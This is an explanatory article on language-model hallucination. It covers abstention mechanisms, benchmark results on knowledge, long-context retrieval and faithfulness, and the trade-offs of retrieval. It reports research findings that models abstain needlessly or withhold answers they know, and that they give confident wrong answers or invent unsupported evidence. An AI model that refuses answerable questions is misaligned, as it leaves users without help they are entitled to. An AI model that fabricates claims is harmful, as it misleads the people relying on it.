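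A positive Δ means the model is more inclined to answer than abstain. In one example, a small Qwen model had a Δ of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so at a temperature of 1 its leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as its leading abstention token (e³·²⁵ ≈ 26). Across the experiment, the sign of Δ matched whether the full reply answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

The questions included some with no known answer and some whose answer was missing from the supplied text. Δ was generally lower on these than on answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the networks contained information about which questions they should decline. But Δ was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

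To find which parts of the network affect the decision to answer, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and each MLP sublayer, which processes the information at each token. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing every gate first towards open and then towards closed. The components whose gates resisted this pressure were the ones that affected the decision, and they made up about 5% of the total in the median model.

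Components that promote answering act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, and the later components are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the answering components by a factor of 10 removed nearly all needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components by a factor of 1,000 barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered.

A small classifier that took the activity of all these components as input and made the decision itself did help. It was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than using the sign of Δ and reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It also worked on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, and the researchers reproduced the gains on models with 27 to 35 billion weights.

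These results support the idea that some hallucinations come from a failure to use available information, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary gaps in knowledge. A network can detect from the text that a passage lacks the answer, whereas a question about an obscure person's birthday looks much like one about a famous person's. The experiment also doesn't show that fine-tuning would correct the same components, because Nguyen and colleagues added a classifier to existing models.

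### Where current models stand

The AA-Omniscience results of late 2026 show how differently leading models treat questions they can't answer. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is the hallucination rate multiplied by the percentage of questions the model didn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the October figures for version 1.1 of the test, and the Artificial Analysis leaderboard gives those for Claude Fable 5.2.

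| Model and reasoning effort | Right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 4% | 2 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 11% | 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65 | 50% | about 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | about 57% | 12 | 67 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the others. For example, Opus 5.5's Net Score of 48 and rate of 50% are possible only if its accuracy was about 65%. GPT-6 Astra had the same rate but a lower Net Score, so it must have given at least 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. On the older version of the test, it gave about 19.

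Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a higher rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Fable 5.2 is more accurate, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy between about 65% and 79%, so it gives 12 to 21 wrong answers per 100 questions. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%.

Fable 5.2 has a much higher hallucination rate than Carbon, but it gives 21 more right answers per 100 questions and only about 7 more wrong ones. Carbon is better only if a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right answer does good. By the same calculation, Argon is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

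The rate can also make a model look worse when its knowledge improves. Fable 5.2 gave 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones and declined 9 questions, so its rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it declined, its rate would have risen to 12 out of 20, or 60%, without any new errors.

The news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a lower figure for Carbon than the 11% in the table, which is for high effort. The report doesn't name an effort setting, but its figure is almost certainly for medium effort, at which Artificial Analysis' own leaderboard lists a rate of 4%.

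A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the older version of the test, or about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% and 15% for Argon on the same version, or 7 to 8 wrong answers. The newer model thus gave 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions and more than 30 fewer wrong ones.

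Argon's rate then fell from 15% to 4% on the new version of the questions, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Part of the fall may be because Artificial Analysis had corrected erroneous and ambiguous questions. When a reference answer is faulty, a correct reply is counted as an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the counted errors for a model that makes few real ones.

Anthropic's models changed less between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly in the older test, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but had a higher hallucination rate, 72.6% compared with 63.6%. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so its overall score stayed level.

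Google claims that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, had the lowest hallucination rate so far in internal tests with Antigravity, its coding tool, according to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. That result is weak evidence of how well the model recalls facts without tools. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) places the model third on its overall index, and its AA-Omniscience leaderboard does not list Neon among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

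In the Chinese account of the announcement, Google presents the lower rate as continued progress and gives no cause. Artificial Analysis describes Argon as much more likely to admit that it doesn't know an answer, which describes the model's behaviour but not its training. The change could have come from new rewards or from closer adherence to the test's instruction about admitting ignorance. The Gemini results show that a leading model can decline most of the questions it would get wrong, but they aren't evidence for R-Tuning, RLCR or any other particular method.

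### What caution costs

Training a model to decline questions can make it withhold right answers. Argon gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about half the AA-Omniscience questions, but the benchmark doesn't show how many of those it could have answered correctly. That would take a second test that forced it to guess. Developers can run such a test on their own questions before and after fine-tuning. If the trained model declines many questions that the original answered correctly, the penalty for wrong answers was probably too large or the training examples were badly labelled.

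Fine-tuning can instead make long answers shorter or vaguer. A biography that states only a nationality and a profession may contain no errors, in which case it would earn the maximum reward if the reward is based on the share of claims that are true. "She was born in the twentieth century" is more likely to be true than a specific date, but much less useful. In Tian's experiment, the model trained on its own confidence wrote biographies with a higher share of true claims than Meta's chat version did, but its biographies had 11 true claims each, compared with 19 for the chat version.

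Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a simple factuality reward led models to write less detailed or less relevant answers. The researchers added rewards for the amount of correct detail and for answering the question well. On average across six sets of questions, the share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points and the level of detail rose by 23%. Training for factuality therefore need not shorten answers, provided the reward also measures the qualities the developer wants to keep.

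Caution learned on one subject carries over only partly to others. Training on Song and colleagues' unanswerable mathematics problems also made models more cautious on factual questions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics. On SimpleQA, its confidence was about as well calibrated as that of much larger models, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. RLCR also improved calibration on subjects outside its training, but Damani and colleagues found that calibration error there often remained high and that a model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

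There are also many reasons to decline, and a training set may cover only one. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about an obscure birthday may still calculate a drug dose when the user hasn't given the patient's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing details or outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises.

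## Finding a fact in a long prompt

When a model declines a question, the user may be able to supply a document that states the answer. A larger context window makes this easier because the user needs to know less about which page holds the answer. Google introduced a window of one million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 later offered ten million, as Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) recounts. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

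A model's *effective context length*, the longest prompt on which it still answers nearly as well as on a short one, can be much shorter than its stated context window.

### How attention picks out a passage

Language models use attention heads to find relevant text. Each head computes a list of numbers, called a query, for the current token and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token. A closer match gives a higher score. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, as it does with the scores of possible next tokens. The head then passes on a weighted average of the information at those earlier tokens.

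Because the attention weights add up to 1, each extra token reduces the weight on the others. Suppose the token that holds the answer has a score of 10 and N unrelated tokens each have a score of 0. The weight on the answer is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N).

| Unrelated tokens | Weight on the answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 2% |

For the answer to keep the same weight in a text ten times as long, its lead in score has to grow by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). Near matches reduce the answer's weight much more per token than unrelated text does. With 1,000 unrelated tokens, adding five tokens with a score of 9 cuts the weight on the answer from 96% to 35%, while adding 9,000 more unrelated tokens cuts it only to 69%.

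A real network has many heads in many layers, and after training, some of them can give the right passage a far bigger lead. The example shows why length makes the task harder, but not at what length a particular model will fail.

### The middle of the prompt

Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that reordering the documents in a prompt could change a model's answer. They asked questions whose answer appeared in only one of the documents and moved that document around. Accuracy was lowest when the document was in the middle and higher when it was near the beginning or the end, as *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarises. No model did equally well at every position, even when it only had to look up a value in a long list.

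*Found in the Middle* (2024) reproduced the effect with Vicuna, a small open model. When the right document was tenth in the prompt, the model's wrong answers tended strongly to draw on the first document. The paper attributes this to a bias in attention, which gave weight to some positions regardless of their content. Correcting the bias allowed the model to use documents in the middle.

The best position for a fact depends on the model and the length of the prompt. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with facts near the end. In long prompts, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. By 2025 the effect had faded, at least for simple searches. Chroma tested 18 models with a fact at 11 positions and found no notable variation in performance.

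### Questions that don't repeat the words of the text

Those simple searches follow the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt popularized in 2023. The test inserts one sentence into a long, unrelated document and asks the model about it. Newer models score almost perfectly. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the sentence is easy to find because it is unrelated to the text around it, and that such an artificial task is a poor guide to real ones. The question also tends to repeat words from the sentence, so the model can succeed by matching them.

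NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Modarressi and colleagues, removes most of the words shared by the question and the passage that answers it. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Chroma criticises the test for measuring outside knowledge as well as retrieval, since 72.4% of its questions need both. But missing knowledge would lower the score at any length, so it doesn't explain why the same kind of question gets harder as the text grows.

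*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small open models on NoLiMa and QA-1, a more conventional task that hides the document containing the answer among other documents. The last column shows the longest tested prompt on which a model kept at least 85% of the accuracy it had at 4,000 tokens.

| Model and test | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | Effective length |
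|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 71.4% | 32K |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | not tested | 8K |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 69.8% | 32K |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% | not tested | 4K |

A model's effective length can therefore depend on the question. The paper's remedy adjusts how the network encodes each token's position, guided by the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens and from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000. The remedy added no knowledge about opera houses, so many of the failures on short prompts must also have been failures to find the sentence.

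Chroma varied the match between question and answer more gradually. For each question, its researchers wrote eight versions of the hidden sentence, some closer in meaning to the question than others, and checked that nothing else in the text answered it. The better models could answer correctly from all eight in short prompts. As the prompts grew, accuracy fell faster on the versions less similar to the question.

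Chroma's researchers also added near matches to the prompts. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The additions included advice from a professor and the classmate's *worst* advice. Adding one near match lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer prompts. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one, so a model's general tendency to guess also affects its errors on long prompts. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, which gives it a commercial interest in the weaknesses of long prompts, but it published its code, and the NoLiMa results are consistent with its findings.

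### Length without distraction

Competition for attention is only part of the problem. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that removing the competing text does not solve it. They inserted filler between the information and the question in short mathematics, coding and general knowledge problems. They also measured whether each model could recite the problem word for word.

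When filler extended each prompt to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. On a task of adding three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy fell by more than half within 7,000 tokens, although its recitation score fell by only 8%.

The filler in those tests was a set of essays, but performance also fell when the researchers used blank spaces instead. In one example, a model was given x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46, and correctly gave x₃ as 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it calculated that x₂ was 100, then answered that it couldn't find x₃ because it didn't have the value of x₂. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount even when the researchers blocked all attention to the filler. The only remaining difference was the distance between the information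 and the question, so distance itself must also reduce performance.

The commercial models' results varied too much to support a general rule. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics fell from 87.8 to 80.8, while Gemini's rose from 83.2 to 89.4. Claude 3.5's score on the multiple-choice problems fell from 82.2 to 14.6, which looks more like a fault in one model than a property of all of them. Two of the four rows of results for Claude are identical, so at least one is probably a copying error. All these models are about two years old or more.

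Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant text, and software then puts the recitation and the question in a new, short prompt. This raised GPT-4o's scores by up to 4% on RULER, a set of artificial long-prompt tests.

### Million-token models in late 2026

The leading models now find individual passages well even in very long prompts. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several similar requests and replies, and the model must reproduce a particular one. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of asking for the second poem about tapirs. The harder version hides eight such items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports these results from September 2026:

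| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

Willison comments that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems of long prompts. That is a fair reading for this kind of search, since the near-identical poems are the kind of competing text that caused errors in Chroma's experiment. But the request names the item's topic and position, so MRCR doesn't test the kind of inference that NoLiMa requires. The model also only has to copy what it finds.

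A model that can find facts in a long prompt may still have more trouble using them as the prompt grows. The GraphWalks test fills the prompt with a list of links between points. According to Agentpedia, which takes its figures from Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million when it had to follow links outwards from a starting point. It scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find the points that link directly to a given one, so most of the trouble came from following chains of links. Length may not explain all of the decline, because, as Chroma points out, longer prompts in this test also contain larger networks of links.

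Models now do well on ordinary documents of moderate length. Artificial Analysis (2025) created its AA-LCR test to measure reasoning that draws on several places in a set of long documents. *AA-LCR v1.1* uses documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Kimi K3 led it in November 2026 with 88.7%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 88.3%. Scores on the original version aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected the answer key. By late October, Artificial Analysis listed AA-LCR as a legacy test, while a harder document test, GDP.pdf, counted towards its main index.

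### Finding everything that matters

Many real questions depend on several facts. If an answer needs five facts and the model has an independent 97% chance of finding each, it has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of finding them all. With 20 facts, the chance falls to 54%. To find all five facts 95% of the time, the model would need to find each one about 99% of the time.

The misses may not be independent, since a model that misreads one table can miss every fact in it. If a model finds each of five facts 97% of the time, its chance of finding all five is between 85%, if it never misses two at once, and 97%, if it always misses them together.

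A model can avoid contradicting a long medical record and still leave out part of the answer. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* asks questions about long, fragmented records from Wisedocs, a company that works with medical claims. An answer passes if it is complete and does not contradict the record. In late November, GPT-6.2 Sol was the best at avoiding contradictions, with 98.9% of its answers free of them. But no model passed more than 43.9% of the time, so more than half of Sol's answers must have been incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest share of complete answers, 64.8%, but passed only 41.7% of the time, so about 23% of its answers were complete but contradicted the record.

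GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, tests models on documents from ten professional fields, including leases, insurance policies and floor plans. Its 100 questions come with PDFs that total 4,592 pages, an average of 46 per question. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, about 13 per question, and an answer passes only if it meets all the criteria for its question. On Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard in November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol was first with 35% and GPT-6 Astra second with 34.2%. Gemini 4 Neon later ranked first with 33.4% on Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, a separate run of the same questions.

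These low scores leave out a lot of partial success. In an earlier round, Surge AI found that GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 25% of the questions. If it had missed criteria independently, it would have met them all on only about 3% of the questions, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain answers.

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) found that models often overlook a small detail that changes the answer. One question asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes the company off the list, but most models ignored the footnote. In an insurance case, models read the clause that grants cover but didn't reach the exclusions that take it away. They also quoted parts of property deeds that later amendments had replaced. In each case, the models found a relevant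 passage but missed the one that determined the answer.

Document length was a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the hardest items were one-line questions about a single table or figure, and many errors came from misaligned columns, misread charts or miscounted symbols on floor plans. In one answer that Artificial Analysis reproduces, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of 11 criteria on a question about a genetic disorder but failed because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype. A longer context window would not have fixed that error, and Garre and colleagues doubt that longer windows alone will close the gap.

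The scores understate how well models handle ordinary documents, because Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models made a serious error on it. In some failures, the model relies on its general knowledge instead of the document, a separate problem that the next section covers.

### Whole documents or selected passages

Retrieval keeps the prompt short, but it fails if the search misses the right passage. Let r be the chance that the search returns the right passage. If the model can't answer without that passage, retrieval is more accurate than supplying the whole text when

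r > accuracy with the whole text / accuracy with a short prompt that contains the passage.

For Qwen2.5-7B on QA-1, accuracy was 86.4% at 4,000 tokens and 71.4% at 64,000. A search that fills a 4,000-token prompt would therefore have to succeed more than 83% of the time to give better accuracy than the whole text. If a model scored 100% on the short prompt and 96% on the whole text, the search would have to succeed more than 96% of the time. As models get better at reading long prompts, retrieval needs a better search to improve accuracy. If a question depends on five passages and the search finds each with a probability of 0.97, it will miss at least one 14% of the time.

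Recent results still favour selection in some settings. In *UNREAL* (2026), selected passages gave better results than the full text on LOFT, a benchmark for long prompts, no matter how many passages the system was allowed to select. However, the paper also found that when the right passage was always in the prompt, other passages returned by the search lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as their number grew. Search returns text that resembles the question, so it also returns the near matches that draw the most attention away from the right passage. Selecting more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds more of these near matches.

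When an answer based on retrieved text is wrong, the developer needs to know whether the search or the reading failed. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to distinguish the two, using texts of 10,000 to a million characters and requiring the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer. According to the paper's title, the problem is the search. But the models that Du and colleagues tested could recite the right text and still fail to use it, so a developer can't assume that one diagnosis fits every system.

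Shortening a prompt helps only if the answer stays in it. LLMLingua-2, which compresses prompts by deleting tokens it rates as unimportant, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on QA-1 from 86.4% to 56.2% at 4,000 tokens. Retrieval can also miss footnotes and exclusions, which may share few words with the question. It is poorly suited to questions about a whole document, such as whether any clause contradicts another, because no single passage contains the answer.

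Retrieval has a much clearer advantage on cost. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. The table uses a document of average GDP.pdf length, at 700 tokens per page.

| Text in the prompt | Tokens | Input cost per question | Per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 5,000 | $0.05 | $50 |
| One 46-page document | 32,000 | $0.32 | $320 |
| A full million-token window | 1,000,000 | $10.00 | $10,000 |

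OpenAI charges separate rates for text it has stored from an earlier prompt, which can make repeated questions about the same document cheaper. Even at full price, including a whole lease or insurance policy in the prompt costs little compared with missing an exclusion. For a large archive, the developer has to use retrieval, because the text won't fit in the context window or would cost too much to read for every question. The search can return whole documents or sections, so that a clause comes with its footnotes and exceptions.

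Some systems already combine the two approaches. UNREAL tests a method that uses the model's own attention to select text. The method splits the prompt into chunks, averages the keys in each chunk and the queries in the question, and ranks the chunks by how well the averages match. OpenAI has added a search function to Codex, its coding tool, for sessions that outgrow the context window. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes as it works and search the earlier text for requirements or test results missing from its notes.

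## Keeping to the text supplied in the prompt

A model can find the right passage and still give an answer that the passage doesn't support. It can also repeat the passage exactly and be wrong if the passage is false. Faithfulness to the supplied text therefore needs its own tests, and a high score on them is not evidence that the text is true.

### One notice, four failures

Suppose the prompt contains this notice from an invented mountain hostel:

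> The hostel is 2,000 metres above sea level, so water boils here at 93 °C. Breakfast is at 7:30. The last bus to the valley leaves at 18:10.

Suppose also that the bus company has since moved the last bus to 17:40. A model with this notice in its prompt could fail in four ways.

| Question | Reply | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When is breakfast? | At 7:30, and it costs €12. | The notice gives no price. |
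| At what temperature does water boil at the hostel? | At 100 °C. | The model gave the sea-level figure from its weights. |
| When is dinner? | At 19:00. | The notice doesn't mention dinner. |
| When does the last bus leave? | At 18:10. | The notice is out of date. |

The replies about breakfast, boiling water and dinner are unfaithful, while the reply about the bus is faithful but false. An unfaithful reply can also be true, since breakfast might really cost €12. Tests of faithfulness still count the price as an error, because a reader who has only the notice can't tell whether an added detail is true.

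### Additions to the source

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a test that catches claims the supplied document doesn't support. Each prompt combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long reply, and an instruction to use only the document. The requests include summaries, rewriting and questions about finance, medicine and law. The people who wrote the requests avoided tasks that need expert knowledge, mathematics or creativity, so most of the difficulty lies in keeping to the text.

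Three judge models then check whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole reply. Because a model could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing, the judges also fail replies that avoid the request, such as a summary stating only that wind energy is clean but "has some challenges too".

In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released a wider set of factuality tests, including a second version of this test with the same prompts and two newer judges. The table shows results from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, including each model's accuracy on the recall test, in which the model answers from its weights.

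| Model | Grounding | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 76% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 59% |
| o3 | 36% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than its predecessor but kept to the supplied text less often, scoring five points lower on grounding, a difference larger than the margins of error. OpenAI's o3 recalled about as much as GPT-5 but did much worse on grounding. OpenAI had observed that o3 tends to make more claims overall, and each additional claim may be one that the supplied text doesn't support.

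The judges also make many mistakes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares them with human ratings of 320 replies, and its percentages imply that people rated 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 35 of the ungrounded replies and rejected 42 of the grounded ones. The other, GPT-5, accepted 22 and rejected 69. A judge that accepted every reply would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either model, but it would have caught none of the ungrounded replies.

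Averaging the two judges' verdicts on those replies gives a score of 70%, where people would have given 79%. A Grounding score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of a model's replies added something to the supplied text. The scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how often each one keeps to the text, provided the judges make similar mistakes with every model.

Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, has also had to replace a weak judge. Since 2023 it has used a purpose-built detection model to track information that models add to summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the limitations of such detectors and a newer method, FaithJudge, which gives the judging model examples of hallucinations that people have already marked.

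### When the weights contradict the prompt

The model that answered "100 °C" had a strong association in its weights and a weaker signal from the notice. A simple way to picture the contest is to multiply odds:

odds of the notice's answer = odds from the weights × effect of the notice

Suppose that, without the notice in the prompt, the model's odds are 19 to 1 for 100 °C over 93 °C, and that adding the notice multiplies the odds of 93 °C by 100. The odds are then about 5 to 1 for 93 °C, a probability of 84%. If the original odds were 999 to 1 for 100 °C, the same notice would raise the probability of 93 °C to only 9%. Real networks may not follow this formula exactly, but it suggests that documents are least likely to override the answers to which a model already gives the highest probability.

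It also suggests that a model should readily follow a document when its weights hold nothing on the subject. That fits the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues in which Gemini 1.5 Flash almost always matched invented celebrities to their descriptions when the facts were in its prompt. By contrast, some of the failures on GDP.pdf, the test with leases and insurance policies, occurred because models used general knowledge instead of the document. A policy often departs from what is usual in its field, and readers most need to know about those departures.

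A developer can test for this failure by changing facts in a document. The developer chooses questions that the model already answers correctly from memory, supplies a document altered to give a different answer, and counts how many replies follow the document, how many give the original answer and how many do neither. A matching set of questions about invented people or places shows how often the model misreads a document when it has no memorized answer. If the model follows 95% of the invented facts and 80% of the altered ones, memory probably accounts for most of the difference.

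Whether a model keeps to a supplied text depends heavily on its instructions. If a hostel notice says water boils there at 93 °C, a model asked only for the boiling point might reasonably treat the figure as a misprint, but a model told to use only the notice should repeat it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that tests of agreement with a supplied text partly measure how well a model follows instructions, and so may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. This matters less to a developer whose application answers from company documents, because the model needs to keep to those documents whatever the reason for its failures.

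### Questions the text doesn't answer

When the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, the best reply is to say so. To measure how often models do this, a researcher has to know whether the text was enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (2024), by Joren and colleagues, judges this separately from the reply. One model is given only the question and the documents, and labels whether a reader could infer the answer from them. Another model grades the reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Combining the two judgements gives six possible outcomes.

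| | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is sufficient | The model used the text or its memory | The model misread or ignored the text | Needless abstention |
| Text is insufficient | The model used its memory or guessed well | The model answered anyway | The right response to a gap |

Accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish wrong replies based on insufficient text, which a better search might fix, from those where the model misread sufficient text, for which a better search could do little. Rating the text doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an application could also do it before the main model replies, and search again if the text is insufficient. One of the paper's prompts, as printed, swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so anyone copying the prompts should read them first.

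*RefusalBench* (2025) deliberately introduces faults into texts. For its short-answer set, the researchers began with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer from the original text, then altered the material. If a model answers an altered item that it should refuse, the alteration is therefore the likely cause. A second set has 1,506 items, each using several documents. The model must either answer or give a code for the type of fault, and a refusal with the wrong code doesn't count as correct. The test records missed and needless refusals separately, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

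Newer models differ widely on a simpler test. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asks models for a metric that the target document doesn't contain. It has 204 questions and places material at the beginning, middle and end of the context window. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, run as an agent, never invented evidence. GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. On 204 questions, that is about four inventions for GPT-5.5 and 38 for Opus 4.8.

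These are good results for the leading models, but a program that always replied "not in the document" would also never invent an answer. One system for Korean policy reports, described earlier, declined every unanswerable question but also some that it should have answered. Missing metrics are also a relatively simple kind of gap. A notice that gave last winter's dinner time would be harder, because the model could adapt the old time into an answer.

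### Faithful answers from false sources

Perfect faithfulness to the supplied text would not have helped the guest who missed the bus. FACTS Grounding would pass the reply "18:10" and would probably fail a model that corrected it from memory, because the instructions forbid outside knowledge. In the medical experiments described earlier, by contrast, a model failed if it accepted an invented clinical detail or repeated a false claim from a hospital note.

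No single rule works for both kinds of test. A model that always follows the prompt will repeat misprints, but if it always relies on its training, it will miss new prices, amended contracts and special conditions, such as the lower boiling point of water on a mountain. The developer has to decide which text the model may treat as possibly wrong. A company's own refund policy is correct by definition, at least for its customers, while a patient's notes can contain mistakes that a doctor would want to know about.

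Attributing a claim to its source can reduce the conflict between following the supplied text and being accurate. "According to the hostel's notice, the last bus leaves at 18:10" is faithful to the text, and it stays true after the timetable changes because it is a claim about the notice. A careful guest will then check with the bus company. A model that suspects the time is wrong can still report it and add the reason for its doubt.

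A second source would reveal that the bus time was old if the model reported the disagreement, but the older models Hintsanen tested often picked one source and kept to it.

### Does web search help?

With web search, the model chooses the source text instead of receiving it in the prompt. This works very well for short questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, which is close to the ceiling because about 3% of the test's questions are faulty. Questions that need several steps are harder. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gave 15 models the same search engine and 1,884 questions, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. The best model answered 83.8% correctly, and no model was right on more than 90% of the questions it attempted.

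HalluHard tests longer answers in conversation. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require a citation for each factual claim.

For each of the three fields with citations, the researchers used 100 starting questions and sampled up to five claims from every reply. A judging system searches for the cited source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For programming, the system checks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and a reply fails if it contains any of them.

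| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

In these results, search considerably reduced the average hallucination rate of both models, halving it for Opus 4.5 and cutting it by 16 points for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. The rate was two or three points higher with search in two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Opus 4.5 on programming, but differences that small could easily be chance with samples of this size. Even with search, about three in ten claims from the best configuration failed.

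The rates measure whether claims are correctly cited and fully supported by their sources, not whether they are true. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and so does one that its source supports only in part. Under the judge's instructions for legal claims, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail a reference. A false claim would pass if the cited page contained the same mistake. The models date from late 2025, and their successors may do better.

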